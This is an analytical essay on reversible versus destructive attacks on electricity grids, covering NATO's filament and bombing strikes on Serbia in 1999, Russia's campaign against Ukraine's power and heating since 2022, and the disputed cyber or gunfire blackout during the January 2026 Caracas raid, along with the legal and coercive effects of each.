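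Anđelković-Lukić and Radović also claim that the fiber causes cancer and that workers who had cleaned the lines died of leukemia within about a year and a half. If that were true, the weapon would not be mild. But their evidence for the deaths is what union presidents and managers at the electricity company told them. They give no names, numbers or medical records, and their laboratory work measured the fibers' composition, not their effects on the body. The animal studies they cite found lung disease, not leukemia. They are also openly hostile to NATO, which they call a terrorist. Still, breathing in glass dust for fifteen hours is plainly bad for the lungs, and someone should have monitored these workers' health afterward.

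### A finger on the light switch

NATO's official reasons for the first attack were military: to shut down the installations supplying power to the Yugoslav Third Army in Kosovo, disrupt military communications and confuse the air defenses. But its spokesman, Jamie Shea, also told reporters on May 3 that the blackout showed NATO had its finger on Yugoslavia's light switch and could turn off the power whenever it wanted.

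Shea's remark is about as close as any government has come to announcing a reversible attack as a threat. He emphasized NATO's control over the power supply and implied that NATO could also choose to leave it on. On May 25, after the explosive attacks had begun, he said more explicitly that if Milošević wanted his people to have water and electricity, he had only to accept NATO's conditions and the campaign would stop.

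In Schelling's terms, that is a complete coercive offer, with a demand, a threat and an assurance. The assurance would have been entirely true three weeks earlier. By May 25, NATO could still promise to stop bombing, but not to restore Belgrade's transformers.

Other officials were more open about the civilian purpose. Hosmer cites NATO officials who acknowledged that the attacks on infrastructure were partly meant to lower the quality of life, so that suffering citizens would question their leaders. Short hoped the public's distress would undermine support for the government. General Wesley Clark, the American commander of NATO's forces, kept saying that his first priority was the army in Kosovo, but he also admitted that disrupting daily life was a goal.

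The military results were modest. The blackouts of late May reached the core of Serbia's air defense network, yet on May 27 its crews reportedly fired more than thirty missiles at NATO aircraft, the most on any night in nearly a month. The Third Army continued its operations in Kosovo. Hosmer finds that the attacks on purely military targets put little pressure on Milošević, and that his commander in Kosovo kept sending him upbeat reports.

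Serbs did not see the attacks as limited. On May 27 the independent Belgrade news agency BETA wrote that the strikes on electricity had convinced ordinary people of what the authorities had long told them, that NATO wanted to punish them collectively and make the country surrender, not to protect Albanians. The army's high command accused NATO of deliberately creating a humanitarian catastrophe. Both statements came after NATO switched to explosives, so they are weak evidence of how people saw the filament attacks.

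On May 9, when NATO had used only filaments on the grid, Varadarajan (1999) reported objections from Indian defense analysts. C. Uday Bhaskar, deputy director of a defense institute in India, said that NATO could not simply go and disrupt Yugoslavia's power supply. K. Santhanam, an adviser to India's military research agency, had warned in January that weapons of this kind would make powerful countries more likely to intervene, because they could use the media to present the intervention as humanitarian. These are the views of two officials in a country that was wary of NATO, but an attacker who wants credit for restraint would need to persuade governments like India's as well as the victim.

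### Why NATO changed weapons

Cole says NATO switched to explosives because the Serbs had become too good at removing the threads. The repair times are consistent with this, and the risk to aircraft was another reason to stop using the filament bombs. The early ones were unguided, so F-117 pilots had to fly below 10,000 feet to drop them accurately, while NATO kept most of its aircraft above 15,000. The Serbs had already shot down one F-117 in March, and a four-hour outage did not justify risking another.

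But quick repairs may not have been the only reason for the switch to explosives, since NATO knew by May 8 how fast the crews were working and still waited two weeks. The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade may explain part of the delay. American aircraft hit the embassy, having misidentified it, on the night of the second filament attack, and for a time afterward NATO allowed no new targets within five miles of the city center. Most transformer yards are farther out than that, but the bombing probably made allied governments more cautious in general.

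NATO was also escalating its attacks on other targets. Its aircraft flew about 150 strike sorties a day at the start of May and more than 250 by the end, against bridges, fuel depots and television transmitters as well as the grid. Hosmer writes that the allies agreed to attack sensitive targets such as Belgrade's electricity only once it was clear that lesser measures would not bring a settlement. On this account, the filaments worked against the switchyards but, like the rest of the campaign up to that point, did not get Milošević to settle.

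The other possibility is that the filaments were a warning. They would have shown that NATO could reach the whole grid, which would have made the threat of worse attacks more credible. Shea's light-switch remark seems to fit this reading. Hosmer also lends it some support. He thinks Serb leaders came to expect devastating attacks partly because they had watched NATO escalate, and his most prominent example is the change from filaments to bombs.

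It is much harder to show that anyone planned it that way. The planners turned to filaments to satisfy Chirac, because they needed permission to attack the grid at all. The Serb officials whom Hosmer quotes talk about ruined bridges and a demolished power industry, and none of them mentions the fibers. The Irish Times also reported, apparently in late May, that NATO was using filaments and high explosives together. If NATO had meant the filaments as a final warning, it would have had no obvious reason to keep dropping them after it started bombing the grid with explosives.

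The United States probably stopped relying on filaments because repairs were quick, and it was able to use explosives instead because the allies were growing impatient. Any value the filament attacks had as a warning seems to have been a side effect. They may also have got some allied governments used to the grid as a target, making the change of weapon a smaller step than the first attack. France, however, was still resisting attacks on infrastructure at the end of May.

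### What made Milošević settle

On June 2, Finland's president, Martti Ahtisaari, and Russia's envoy, Viktor Chernomyrdin, brought NATO's terms to Belgrade. Milošević asked each of them whether accepting them was what he had to do to stop the bombing. Both said yes, and he accepted the next day.

Hosmer concludes that Milošević settled mainly because he feared what would follow a refusal. Milošević and those around him believed NATO was about to destroy the rest of the country's infrastructure, and Hosmer thinks the prospect of a long loss of electricity worried them most. Electricity heated about half of Yugoslav homes directly, and another quarter depended on heating plants that needed it to pump hot water. Many apartment buildings had no chimneys, so people could not burn wood instead. More than half the population stored winter food in deep freezers. Ljubiša Ristić, the president of a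 party allied with Milošević, said it had been the last moment to save Belgrade from a "more permanent loss of bridges, electricity, and infrastructure."

Hosmer argues that the prospect of further outages put more pressure on Serb leaders than the outages they had already suffered. He says leaders in Japan in 1945 and in several later wars also gave in more because of the damage they expected than because of the damage already done. He doubts that Short's plan to black out Belgrade on the first night would have ended the war in three or four weeks, as Short predicted. Such a blackout might have amounted to "killing the hostage", leaving the Serb leaders with little more to lose.

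Hosmer's account is in tension with Pape's earlier finding that punishing civilians fails, but does not flatly contradict it, since Hosmer also thinks the Serbs had no military response left. It does little to support the case for filaments, because Serb leaders said they feared annihilation, and a threat to cut the power for another four hours would not have caused that kind of fear.

Hosmer's evidence consists largely of what Serb leaders said after they had given up Kosovo, when they had reason to exaggerate the threat from NATO to justify the surrender. He partly concedes this weakness. General Nebojša Pavković, who commanded the Third Army, told angry reservists that NATO would have razed every city in Serbia. But Milošević asked the two envoys about the bombing before he had a surrender to justify.

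The public also seems to have been tired of the war before the blackouts began. Vuk Drašković, a deputy prime minister, called for a compromise on April 25, a week before the first one. The largest protests, in the town of Kruševac and its neighbors in mid-May, were by families who wanted their sons back from Kosovo. The blackouts made daily life much harder after that, though less so for the country's leaders. One opposition politician urged the government to come out of its bunker, "where they have both electricity and water."

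Other accounts put less weight on the bombing. General Sir Michael Jackson, the British officer who led the peacekeeping force into Kosovo, thought Russia's decision to back the Western position was the most important single event. Clark wrote in his memoirs that Milošević conceded mainly because of the prospect of a ground invasion and the arrival of American attack helicopters in Albania. A UN tribunal had also indicted Milošević for crimes against humanity on May 27.

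The case for the invasion threat is the weaker of the two. NATO would have needed at least 150,000 troops and two or three months to assemble them, and as late as May 28 the US defense secretary, William Cohen, said that the allies had no consensus for an invasion. Hosmer points out that two well-known books that stress the threat, one by Dusko Doder and Louise Branson and the other by Ivo Daalder and Michael O'Hanlon, cite no Serb source for it. He found one himself, a senior Yugoslav official who told US government auditors that fear of an invasion had been a primary factor. Hosmer thinks the threat probably added to the pressure, partly because the Serbs would have expected much heavier bombing before an invasion.

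Russia's role is harder to separate from the bombing, and may not need to be, because by Milošević's account Russian diplomacy worked by removing the last limit on the air campaign. He later explained that if he had rejected a proposal that even Russia supported, the world would have written the Serbs off as impossible to reason with, and NATO would have felt free to bomb harder. Chernomyrdin had also spent many hours telling him what would be left of Yugoslavia if he held out.

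The terms themselves had become a little easier to accept. Yugoslavia's foreign minister, Živadin Jovanović, stressed that they guaranteed the country's territorial integrity and gave the United Nations, rather than NATO, authority over Kosovo. So Milošević had something to show for eleven weeks of war, and he told the public that he had won.

Haulman (2015), in *The U.S. Air Force in the Air War Over Serbia, 1999*, calls this the first air campaign to produce victory without ground forces. That is accurate if "ground forces" means NATO's own troops, but it leaves out Russia, the invasion planning and the Albanian rebels who were fighting the Third Army. Power facilities were also only 19 of the 421 fixed targets that NATO attacked. The loss of electricity seems to have helped bring about the settlement, mainly by showing Serbia's leaders what the winter would be like. No one has identified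 a concession that the filament attacks produced on their own.

### What the tribunal's committee decided

During the bombing, Yugoslavia complained about it to the UN's war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, and the prosecutor set up a committee to review the evidence. Others complained too. The complaints alleged, among other things, that NATO had deliberately attacked civilian infrastructure and had caused excessive civilian deaths by trying to fight without casualties of its own.

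The committee recommended in June 2000 that the prosecutor not investigate either the campaign as a whole or particular incidents. It accepted that NATO had made mistakes and that the choice of some targets "may be subject to legal debate." But it thought that in every case either the law was not clear enough or investigators were unlikely to find sufficient evidence against anyone.

That decision not to prosecute leaves open whether the attacks on the grid were lawful. The grid was not at the center of the dispute. Anđelković-Lukić and Radović list five incidents that Yugoslavia emphasized in its complaint: the attacks on a passenger train, a refugee convoy, the state television building, the Chinese embassy and the village of Koriša. People died in all of them. Any deaths from the blackouts were less visible, and nobody appears to have carefully counted deaths from failed pumps or hospital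 equipment.

Human Rights Watch investigated on the ground and was more critical. It estimated that about 500 civilians had died in the bombing, more than half of them in attacks on illegitimate or questionable targets. It listed nine targets that it said had no military function: the television building, a heating plant in Belgrade and seven bridges. No transformer yard was among them. Amnesty International went further and called the attack on the television building a war crime.

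NATO's statements are probably the best argument against the legality of the grid attacks. Cutting the power to radars and command posts can offer the definite military advantage that the law requires. But NATO officials had said that part of the purpose was to make civilians miserable enough to turn on their government, and it is hard to see how that could offer such an advantage. The shorter outage from a filament attack would make it easier to argue that the harm to civilians was proportionate, but it would not answer this objection.

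Hosmer drew a different lesson from the complaints. He worried that fear of prosecution would make American and allied leaders reluctant to order attacks on dual-use targets, which he thought might be the most effective way to coerce a government. He advised the United States not to accept any international obligation that could put its people on trial for hitting targets its own lawyers had approved.

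## Ukraine since 2022: a campaign to destroy the grid

Russia has attacked Ukraine's power system with missiles and drones since October 2022. Unlike the American planners of 1991, Russian commanders have made no visible effort to spare the equipment. Russia's military hackers used a milder method in 2015 and 2016, when they switched off parts of the same grid for a few hours.

Before the invasion of February 2022, Ukraine could generate about 44 gigawatts and needed about 26 in winter. The Russian army soon occupied territory with some 18 gigawatts of that capacity, including the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, which had supplied about a fifth of the country's electricity. These figures come from *Attacks on Ukraine's Energy Infrastructure* (2024), a report by the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine, which visited seven damaged plants and substations. Demand also fell as people fled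 or came under occupation, but Ukraine had lost most of its spare capacity before missiles began hitting its substations.

### From substations to heating plants

Between October 10, 2022 and February 2023, Russia launched at least thirteen waves of attacks on the power system, in 19 of Ukraine's 24 regions and in Kyiv. It aimed mainly at the substations that carry power across the country. The attacks killed at least 116 civilians. By the end of December, the average household had spent five weeks out of twelve without electricity, and by April 2023 Russia had damaged 45 percent of the transformers on Ukraine's main high-voltage lines.

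After a year of occasional strikes, Russia turned to the power plants. On March 22, 2024, it fired 88 missiles and 63 drones in about two hours, and about 1.5 million people lost power. It launched eight more waves of attacks by the end of August. UN monitors recorded 36 strikes on generating plants and at least 101 on transmission and distribution. Substations and lines were still the most common targets, but the damage to the plants was the greater loss. Ukraine lost about nine gigawatts of capacity, roughly half of the previous winter's peak demand. By June, 73 percent of the generating units in its thermal power plants were out of service.

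Operators had relied on thermal and hydroelectric plants to raise output when demand rose. Nuclear reactors supply more than half of Ukraine's electricity but run at a fairly steady level, so they could not make up the evening shortfall. In summer, parts of the country, including Kyiv, went without power for twelve hours a day or more. Russia did not strike the nuclear plants under Ukrainian control, but its attacks on substations caused some reactors to shut down or disconnect temporarily.

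During 2025 Russia increasingly struck gas production sites (S&P Global, 2025), and the following winter it attacked heating as well. Between October 2025 and March 2026 it carried out at least 423 attacks on electricity facilities and 74 on heating plants and related equipment, according to *UN report details increase in civilian deaths* (United Nations in Ukraine, 2026). Outages routinely lasted up to 18 hours a day. At times people had electricity for only a couple of hours, according to the UN human rights office's *Attacks against Ukraine’s energy infrastructure and update on the human rights situation* (OHCHR, 2026). The winter was Ukraine's coldest since 2010, with temperatures below −20°C, and many people had no heating or hot water for weeks.

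The attacks intensified again in the autumn of 2026. *The War on the Grid* (Global Rift, 2026) reports that on the night of October 13, Russia seriously damaged 26 energy sites and left at least 600,000 people without power. At the end of the month, a strike cut power to more than 350,000 people in the city of Dnipro, and on November 8 another 600,000 lost power in the surrounding region. By December 4, the grid operator had imposed scheduled outages around the clock in most of the country.

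The World Bank estimated the damage from the first winter at $12 billion, and power companies' losses had passed $18 billion by May 2024. Both figures predate most of the attacks on power plants and all of those in the winter of 2025–26.

### Hitting the same plant three times

Russia first attacked transformers and later generator halls, which usually take even longer to restore. At one large thermal plant, the UN monitors found that missiles had brought down the protective roof, destroying the generating equipment underneath. Energy executives told the monitors that some of the destroyed equipment would take a year or more to manufacture and install.

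Russia also kept attacking sites that crews had repaired. In the first winter it badly damaged another large thermal plant, and workers took about a year to get part of it running. Missiles hit the plant again in 2024. Workers restored some production, but more missiles stopped it completely a few weeks later. An attacker who wanted only to interrupt supply might also strike a plant that had restarted, as the United States did in 1991, but Russia struck some Ukrainian sites repeatedly until nothing was left to repair.

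By November 2026, repeat strikes were damaging equipment before crews could finish repairs, according to *Russia is trying to break Ukraine's power grid before winter* (Mukhina, 2026). *Fix it, get hit again* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that Ukraine's energy minister, Denys Shmyhal, accused Russia of targeting the crews themselves. More than a hundred energy workers had died on duty by early 2024. Those deaths don't prove the accusation, because repeat strikes on equipment also endanger the people repairing it, but some incidents are harder to explain that way. *Російські атаки пошкодили енергетику в шести областях* (h.ua, 2026) reports that an attack killed three energy workers in Kyiv on December 2, 2026, and that around the same time others were wounded in the Poltava region when a strike hit their vehicle.

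The timing of the attacks suggests that civilians are the target, though less clearly than people often claim. A new round has come every autumn, as people start to need heating, but the campaign against the power plants began in late March 2024 and ran through the summer. Destroying a plant in June can still cause power shortages in January if replacing it takes a year.

NATO's attacks on Serbia were over in about a month, and most of the damage came in the last two weeks.

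| | Serbia, filaments | Serbia, explosives | Ukraine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Period | Two nights in May 1999 | Late May to early June 1999 | Since October 2022 |
| Equipment lost | Little reported | About 35% of power capacity | 45% of main transformers damaged by April 2023; about 9 gigawatts of generating capacity lost in 2024 |
| Time to restore | 15 hours, then 4 | Weeks or months | A year or more for some equipment; the UN does not expect full generating capacity back by the winter of 2026–27 |

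Repairs have taken longer in Ukraine than in Serbia, partly because Serbia's crews could work undisturbed once Milošević had settled. Ukraine's crews had about a year of only occasional strikes after the first winter, but Russia then went back to bombing sites they had repaired.

### Retaliation, arms factories and cold apartments

President Vladimir Putin announced the campaign in October 2022 as a response to a Ukrainian attack on the Kerch bridge, which links Russia to occupied Crimea, and to alleged sabotage at a power station in the Kursk region. According to *Justice for Victims of Missile Attacks in Ukraine* (Marchuk, 2024), he said the missiles were hitting energy, military command and communications facilities. In April 2024 he added that strikes on energy affected Ukraine's arms industry and so served his aim of demilitarizing the country.

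Retaliation is a poor legal defense because the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions forbids reprisals against civilian objects. The argument about arms factories deserves more attention, because Griffith thought attacks on electricity made military sense only in a long war against a country that makes its own weapons. Ukraine, with its large drone industry, now fits that description better than Iraq or Serbia did.

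But Russia has attacked more than the power that arms factories use. Its Defense Ministry regularly announced that its missiles had targeted and hit electricity infrastructure. The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine accepted that a power plant supplying a weapons factory or a base could be a lawful target, but objected that each plant needs its own assessment and that the military gain from weakening a whole country's grid is too remote to justify the harm. Arms production also does little to explain attacks on heating. Nearly 95 percent of Kyiv's residents get their heat through pipes from central plants. Some of those plants also generate electricity, but the loss of heat mostly affects people in apartments.

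In October 2026 a UN commission of inquiry concluded that Russia had attacked Ukraine's energy system under a state policy of depriving civilians of essential services and making them suffer. The commission called the attacks war crimes and crimes against humanity, according to United Nations in Ukraine's *Russian authorities committed crimes against humanity through attacks on Ukraine’s energy infrastructure* (2026). It drew on accounts from 255 people who had lived through the outages, including a man in Kyiv who had forced himself to stay awake at night for fear of freezing to death.

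Such accounts are better evidence of suffering than of intent. To establish intent, the commission relied on what Russian commanders must have known about heating in winter and on Russia's official statements. In an August 2026 statement, the Defense Ministry promised more strikes and told Ukrainians that they would freeze in the winter, according to h.ua's *Комісія ООН назвала удари Росії по енергетиці України воєнними злочинами* (2026). The ministry addressed this threat to the population, which is hard to reconcile with a campaign against arms factories.

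### Warrants for four commanders

In 2000 the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia declined to investigate NATO's bombing, but the International Criminal Court (ICC) has issued arrest warrants for four senior Russian officials over the attacks on Ukraine's grid. The first two, in March 2024, were for Sergei Kobylash, who commanded Russia's long-range bombers, and Viktor Sokolov, who commanded the Black Sea Fleet. In June the court added Sergei Shoigu, the defense minister at the time of the attacks, and Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the General Staff.

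All four face the same three charges for strikes on power plants and substations between October 10, 2022 and March 9, 2023. Two are the war crimes of directing attacks at civilian objects and causing civilian harm that was excessive compared with the military advantage. The third is the crime against humanity of "other inhumane acts", which means intentionally causing great suffering or serious injury as part of a state policy.

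The International Criminal Court's *Situation in Ukraine* (2024) reports the judges' finding that even where an installation may have been a military objective, the expected harm to civilians would have been clearly excessive. A target's dual use is therefore not a complete defense. The warrants cover only the first winter, when Russia was mostly hitting substations and had not yet destroyed most of the thermal plants. Substations are easier to repair, but the commanders still faced warrants for attacking them. A much shorter outage might not have led to warrants, since the charge of excessive harm depends on what civilians could be expected to suffer.

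A warrant requires only reasonable grounds to believe the suspect committed a crime, which is far less than a conviction requires. Marchuk points out that prosecutors would still have to link each commander to particular strikes, and the court has kept its evidence secret to protect witnesses. The Kremlin says it does not recognize the court's decisions because Russia never joined the court.

### Ukraine's strikes on Russian power

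Ukraine has replied mainly by attacking Russian oil refineries, which supply fuel to the army and money to the state. In the winter of 2025–26 it also struck electricity and heating facilities in the Belgorod region, across the border from Kharkiv, and Russian authorities reported temporary outages. In June 2026 the UN human rights office recorded at least twelve Ukrainian attacks on power facilities in occupied Crimea that led to emergency or scheduled outages. Data centers in both countries also came under attack in 2026.

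These strikes are far fewer than Russia's, but Moscow has begun to plan for more. Stanovych (2026) reports in *Russia calls its power grid stable but prepares for plant failures* that Russia's energy minister calls the grid stable while listing the mobile generators and spare equipment the government has ready. In a draft decree, the same ministry says that damage from sabotage and "unlawful interference" directly affects the output of electricity and heat.

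Nobody outside Russia can say much about the harm to civilians there. The UN commission tried to investigate, but Russia refused it access and did not answer its questions.

Each government describes its own attacks as a response to the other's. Putin cited the attack on the Kerch bridge, and President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said in October 2026, after the strikes on Dnipro, that every Russian attack gets a "fully justified response". Because both sides carry out attacks, each can offer to stop if the other does, and each energy truce has involved both Ukraine and Russia holding their fire.

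### Three truces

On March 18, 2025, US President Donald Trump proposed to Putin by phone that both sides stop attacking energy infrastructure for thirty days. Putin agreed, and the Kremlin said he gave the order to his forces immediately. A week later, after separate talks with each side in Saudi Arabia, American officials announced the terms. Ukraine would not attack refineries, fuel depots and ports, and Russia would not attack the Ukrainian energy sector. LB.ua's *What was agreed in Riyadh* (2025) reports that the negotiators spent longest on the list of protected sites and that only Russia published one.

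The sides did not agree on when the thirty days had begun. Russia counted from the phone call, and Ukraine from the announcement a week later. Ukraine counted more than thirty Russian violations, including a damaged transformer in the Mykolaiv region, and Russia's Foreign Ministry accused Ukraine of more than eighty. Nobody monitored compliance, and neither count has independent support. Ukraine did stop its drone strikes on refineries and fuel depots, according to The Kyiv Independent's *There was no ceasefire* (2025). On April 18 the Kremlin announced that the month was over and that Putin had issued no new instructions.

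A shorter pause followed in late January 2026, during the severe cold, when Trump said Putin had agreed not to attack Kyiv and other cities for a week. DW (2026) reported that the Kremlin described the pause as covering only Kyiv and ending on February 1. Zelenskyy said there was no formal truce, but that Ukraine was ready to reciprocate. He also said Russia had switched to bombing roads and railways.

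*A sham energy truce* (2026), by the Polish research institute OSW, reports that attacks on the power system fell noticeably for a few days. Then, on the night of February 2, Russia launched 450 drones and 71 missiles, its largest barrage of the year so far, and caused mass blackouts. Under the Kremlin's terms, the pause had already expired and the attack was not a breach, but it came within hours of Trump telling reporters that Putin had agreed to hold off. The Kyiv Independent (2026) judged that Russia's restraint was meant to manage Washington rather than to end the war.

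Trump announced another "energy ceasefire" on October 11, 2026. Zelenskyy said he knew of no deal but would accept one if Moscow did, according to The National's *Trump says Russia and Ukraine agree to 'energy ceasefire'* (2026). Moscow did not comment. An American official said the two sides would first stop attacking refineries and might later extend the deal to power plants and grids. A Ukrainian official objected that Ukraine had only one refinery, which Russia had already hit repeatedly, ForUA's *У США пояснили суть «енергетичного перемир'я» між РФ та Україною* (2026) reports. Ukraine would have given up strikes on Russian refineries, its best means of retaliation, while its own power plants stayed exposed. Two days after the announcement, Russia hit the 26 energy sites. By the end of the month, a Ukrainian drone had set another refinery on fire.

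A government can quickly pause a destructive campaign if one person can give the order. But a pause doesn't restore power. Ukraine's transformers and turbines were still destroyed, and Russia could only offer to stop destroying more. That offer provided little of the assurance that coercion needs, because Russia's promises had lasted a month at most and the Kremlin reserved the right to decide when they ended.

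A pause in a long campaign also gives both sides reason to be suspicious, because Ukraine can use it to repair substations and Russia can use it to save up missiles. It is unclear whether Russia did so in January 2026, but after a barrage of that size Ukrainians had good reason to suspect it. Zelenskyy was willing to accept another truce in October, but this does not show that he trusted the offer, since a side risks little by agreeing to stop if the other side stops.

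### Four winters without surrender

Ukraine has made no known territorial concession in return for electricity. Its clearest concession was to stop attacking refineries for a few weeks in 2025, in exchange for Russian restraint. Russia had originally demanded far more. The blackouts may have made Kyiv more flexible in peace talks in ways that outsiders can't see, but pressure from Washington and from the front has also affected the talks.

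Public opinion did not follow the blackouts closely. In polls by the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology, about 87 percent of Ukrainians opposed giving up any territory both in September 2022, just before the campaign began, and in February 2023, after a winter of outages. The share fell to about half by the end of 2024, but much of the drop came between mid-2023 and February 2024, when Russia was mostly leaving the grid alone and Ukraine's counteroffensive had failed.

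Many people left the country instead. In July 2024, 49 percent of the people UN staff interviewed at the border as they left Ukraine gave the energy situation as a reason. Ukraine's central bank expected the war to drive another 500,000 people out of the country in 2024 and 2025, and named damage to the power system as a major cause. Emigration weakens Ukraine's economy but gives Russia no leverage in negotiations.

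Imported power helped Ukraine meet demand. It had connected its grid to continental Europe's in March 2022, three weeks after the invasion. In the winter of 2023–24 it could generate about 17.8 gigawatts while demand peaked at 18.5, and its neighbors covered the difference. Imports could not cover the shortfall after 2024, because the lines from Europe could carry only a little over two gigawatts and Ukraine had lost nine.

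The grid operator therefore rationed the remaining electricity. Engineers told the UN monitors that people could cope fairly well with outages of a few hours on a published schedule, but that sudden, prolonged blackouts would do far more harm. Crews kept returning to damaged substations, partly to keep the outages predictable. Hospitals, water utilities and businesses bought generators. After the October 2026 attack, the grid operator's head, Vitalii Zaichenko, advised businesses and households to get their own sources of power.

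Many small generators are harder to destroy than one large plant, but they cost a lot to run. Some medical facilities in southern Ukraine burned 700 liters of fuel a day. A generator that keeps an operating room lit also usually won't power the elevator that takes patients there. Heating is the hardest service to decentralize. A family in a Kyiv high-rise can buy a battery for its lights, but its radiators depend on a distant plant and electric pumps. If the water stops moving in freezing weather, the pipes can burst.

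## Caracas, January 2026: a blackout attributed to hackers

At about 1:50 a.m. on January 3, 2026, US forces attacked Caracas, seized Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro and took him to the United States. Parts of the city lost power during the raid. President Trump attributed the outage to "a certain expertise that we have", and US officials later said that hackers had turned the power off and could turn it back on within minutes. If they were right, this attack was more reversible than any that used filaments, which have to be cleaned up. But US forces also appear to have damaged at least three substations with gunfire, and that damage alone could explain the blackout.

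### What the officials described

Unnamed officials gave The New York Times the fullest version of the hacking account. According to SecurityWeek's *New Reports Reinforce Cyberattack’s Role in Maduro Capture Blackout*, they said that most residents lost power only briefly, but some neighborhoods near the base where Maduro was staying were without it for much longer. In their account, cyberattacks also interfered with air defense radars, which helped the helicopters arrive undetected.

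Latin Times, summarizing the same report, adds that planners chose the hours before dawn partly because most people would be asleep. This is weak evidence of concern for civilians, since a helicopter raid needs darkness anyway. Medical workers knew of no deaths in hospitals. Many hospitals had generators because of years of blackouts, so the same outage might have done more harm in a city with a reliable grid.

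Officials have said less on the record. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that US Cyber Command and Space Command had been "layering different effects" to prepare the way. Cyber Command later praised its staff for bringing "cyber effects and intelligence" to the mission, in a passage that does not mention electricity. The US cyber strategy of March 2026, quoted in CSIS's *What Does the New Cyber Strategy Really Mean?*, says the operation left adversaries "blind and uncomprehending", which could refer to the radars. Defense One (2026) does list the power grid among the targets of the cyber effects, in its coverage of a general's Senate testimony. But as of mid-February, the Pentagon and Cyber Command had not publicly confirmed that hackers caused the outage.

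Some outside experts thought the blackout looked like a cyberattack. Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* (2026) gives three reasons: only areas near the operation lost power, the lights went out at once without flickering, and several substations were working again within two hours. "If they bombed it, it wouldn't come back on right away," said Gary Barlet, a former Air Force cyber officer.

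Gunfire would explain the first two signs just as well. Shooting up a substation darkens the area it serves, and the lights go out at once when its breakers open. Barlet's point about the quick recovery is stronger, but operators can often route power around a wrecked substation, and the substations that came back may never have been hit. J. Michael Daniel, a former White House cyber official, suggested that spies or Venezuelan accomplices might have flipped the switches by hand.

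### Bullet holes and leaking oil

Fortune's *America hacked Venezuela's grid to literally turn off the lights* (2026) attributes the blackout to manipulated control systems and rules out bombed towers and severed lines. But starting January 5, photographs and videos from Caracas showed bullet holes, destroyed equipment, blown doors and leaking oil at two substations, Panamericana and Escuela Militar. Later videos showed a third damaged substation, at the Fuerte Tiuna military base, where some fires were still burning.

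Airwars (2026), which records civilian harm in war, published the locations of the first two sites and reproduced a statement by the state power company, Corpoelec. The company said the attack had severely damaged both substations and put four 69-kilovolt lines out of service. The electricity minister also found damage in Panamericana's control room.

Panamericana supplied five circuits, including the one for Escuela Militar. Losing Panamericana could have cut power to neighborhoods whose own equipment was intact. Crews could then have reconnected some of them through other lines. That would produce the mix of short and long outages that people reported, without any hacking.

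The experts who reviewed the footage for CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* agreed that the visible damage was enough to cause the outages. Earl Shockley, who spent forty years in power-grid operations, pointed to .50-caliber bullet holes in the walls. Patrick Miller, who runs a company that advises utilities on security, asked why anyone planning to "shoot up the substations" would also need hackers. The Venezuelan government blamed missiles, but several of the experts thought fire from helicopters and planes was more likely.

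The United States may also have used filaments. RUSI's *Layered Ambiguity*, a commentary from a British defense think tank, says the operation included graphite bombs but offers no physical evidence. Filaments would be consistent with a quick recovery. However, Corpoelec's statement mentions no fibers, and a government eager to publicize what the Americans had done would have had good reason to display any it found, as the manager of the Doura plant did in Baghdad in 1991.

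It is also unclear how much of Caracas lost power. Valentina Aguana, a Venezuelan systems engineer in Spain whose team works inside the country, told CyberScoop that the team never saw a widespread blackout. She said power returned within minutes in a few areas and within a couple of hours in the rest. *How Did the Internet Respond in Venezuela on 3 January?* (Peirano, Faria and Acosta, 2026) reports that only one of 42 internet measurement devices in Venezuela lost its connection, and only briefly. This is weak evidence about Caracas because the devices were spread around the country and some may have had backup power.

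Both accounts could be partly right. Shockley suggests that hackers might have cut the power first and gunfire then kept crews from restoring it before the raid was over. Retired Rear Admiral Mark Montgomery, a former operations director for US forces in the Pacific, thinks a cyberattack may have preceded the missiles so that more of them would get through.

On this reading, the hackers caused the outages lasting minutes, and the damaged substations caused the longer ones. This probably best reconciles the officials' account with the photographs, but the evidence for the hacking is much weaker than the evidence for the physical damage, which includes visible bullet holes. The hacking claim rests mostly on anonymous officials whose government benefits from a reputation for precision.

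If Shockley is right, the Americans followed a reversible attack with a destructive one, as they had at Doura in 1991, but this time in one night.

### Thirty-six hours or three days

Reports differ on how long the neighborhoods near the base went without power, although they cite the same New York Times article. SecurityWeek and Latin Times report up to 36 hours. *Why I’m withholding certainty that “precise” US cyber-op disrupted Venezuelan electricity* (Goodin, 2026) and SC Media's *Cyber strikes during Maduro’s capture substantiated* report three days.

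SC Media relied on SecurityWeek, whose article now gives 36 hours. The most likely explanation is that The New York Times first published the longer figure and then changed it, and that SecurityWeek followed. Thirty-six hours is therefore probably the officials' figure, but it may be slightly too low, because the electricity ministry's Telegram account, minenergia_ve (2026), posted on January 4 that workers were still restoring service. The post is marked 18:44 with no time zone, so it appeared about 37 to 41 hours after the attack began.

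The ministry may have been slow to post, but other evidence also points to long outages. On January 4, Corpoelec listed five areas where it had restored power and more than forty places still without it, including Fuerte Tiuna and the university campus. Caixin's *Hoarding, Inflation and Fear* (2026) shows a Caracas hotel without power or water that day, where soldiers were running gasoline generators. Aguana's figure of a couple of hours is therefore too short for some neighborhoods. No published record shows when the last of them got its power back, so a three-day outage remains possible.

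Even 36 hours is more than twice as long as Serbian crews needed to restore power after the first filament attack in 1999, though that attack blacked out most of the country. The longest outages in Caracas were local and probably lasted so long because of bullet damage.

### Who turns the power back on

Operators routinely open and close circuit breakers remotely. A hacker who can send the same commands can cut the power without a short circuit, so no arc burns the equipment and there are no fibers to remove. In principle, the hacker can also restore power by closing the breakers again, whereas only the victim's repair crews can restore it after a filament attack.

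Hackers are known to have caused blackouts before. According to Goodin, Russian hackers cut power to more than 225,000 people in Ukraine in December 2015, and grid workers took more than six hours to restore it. Almost exactly a year later, Russian hackers attacked the Ukrainian grid again, using software that could switch substation lines off and on. Such software gives an attacker a technical means of undoing the attack. Both outages were far smaller than those Russian missiles have caused since 2022.

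The 2015 attack also shows a weakness of using such power cuts as leverage. If the equipment is intact, the victim's own workers can often restore power. To keep its leverage, the attacker has to prevent this, and the obvious ways to do so, damaging equipment or disabling the systems the workers rely on, make the attack harder to undo.

The officials said the hackers could restore power in Caracas as well as cut it. Some lights came back within minutes, but an outside observer can't tell from that whether hackers or Corpoelec operators restored the power.

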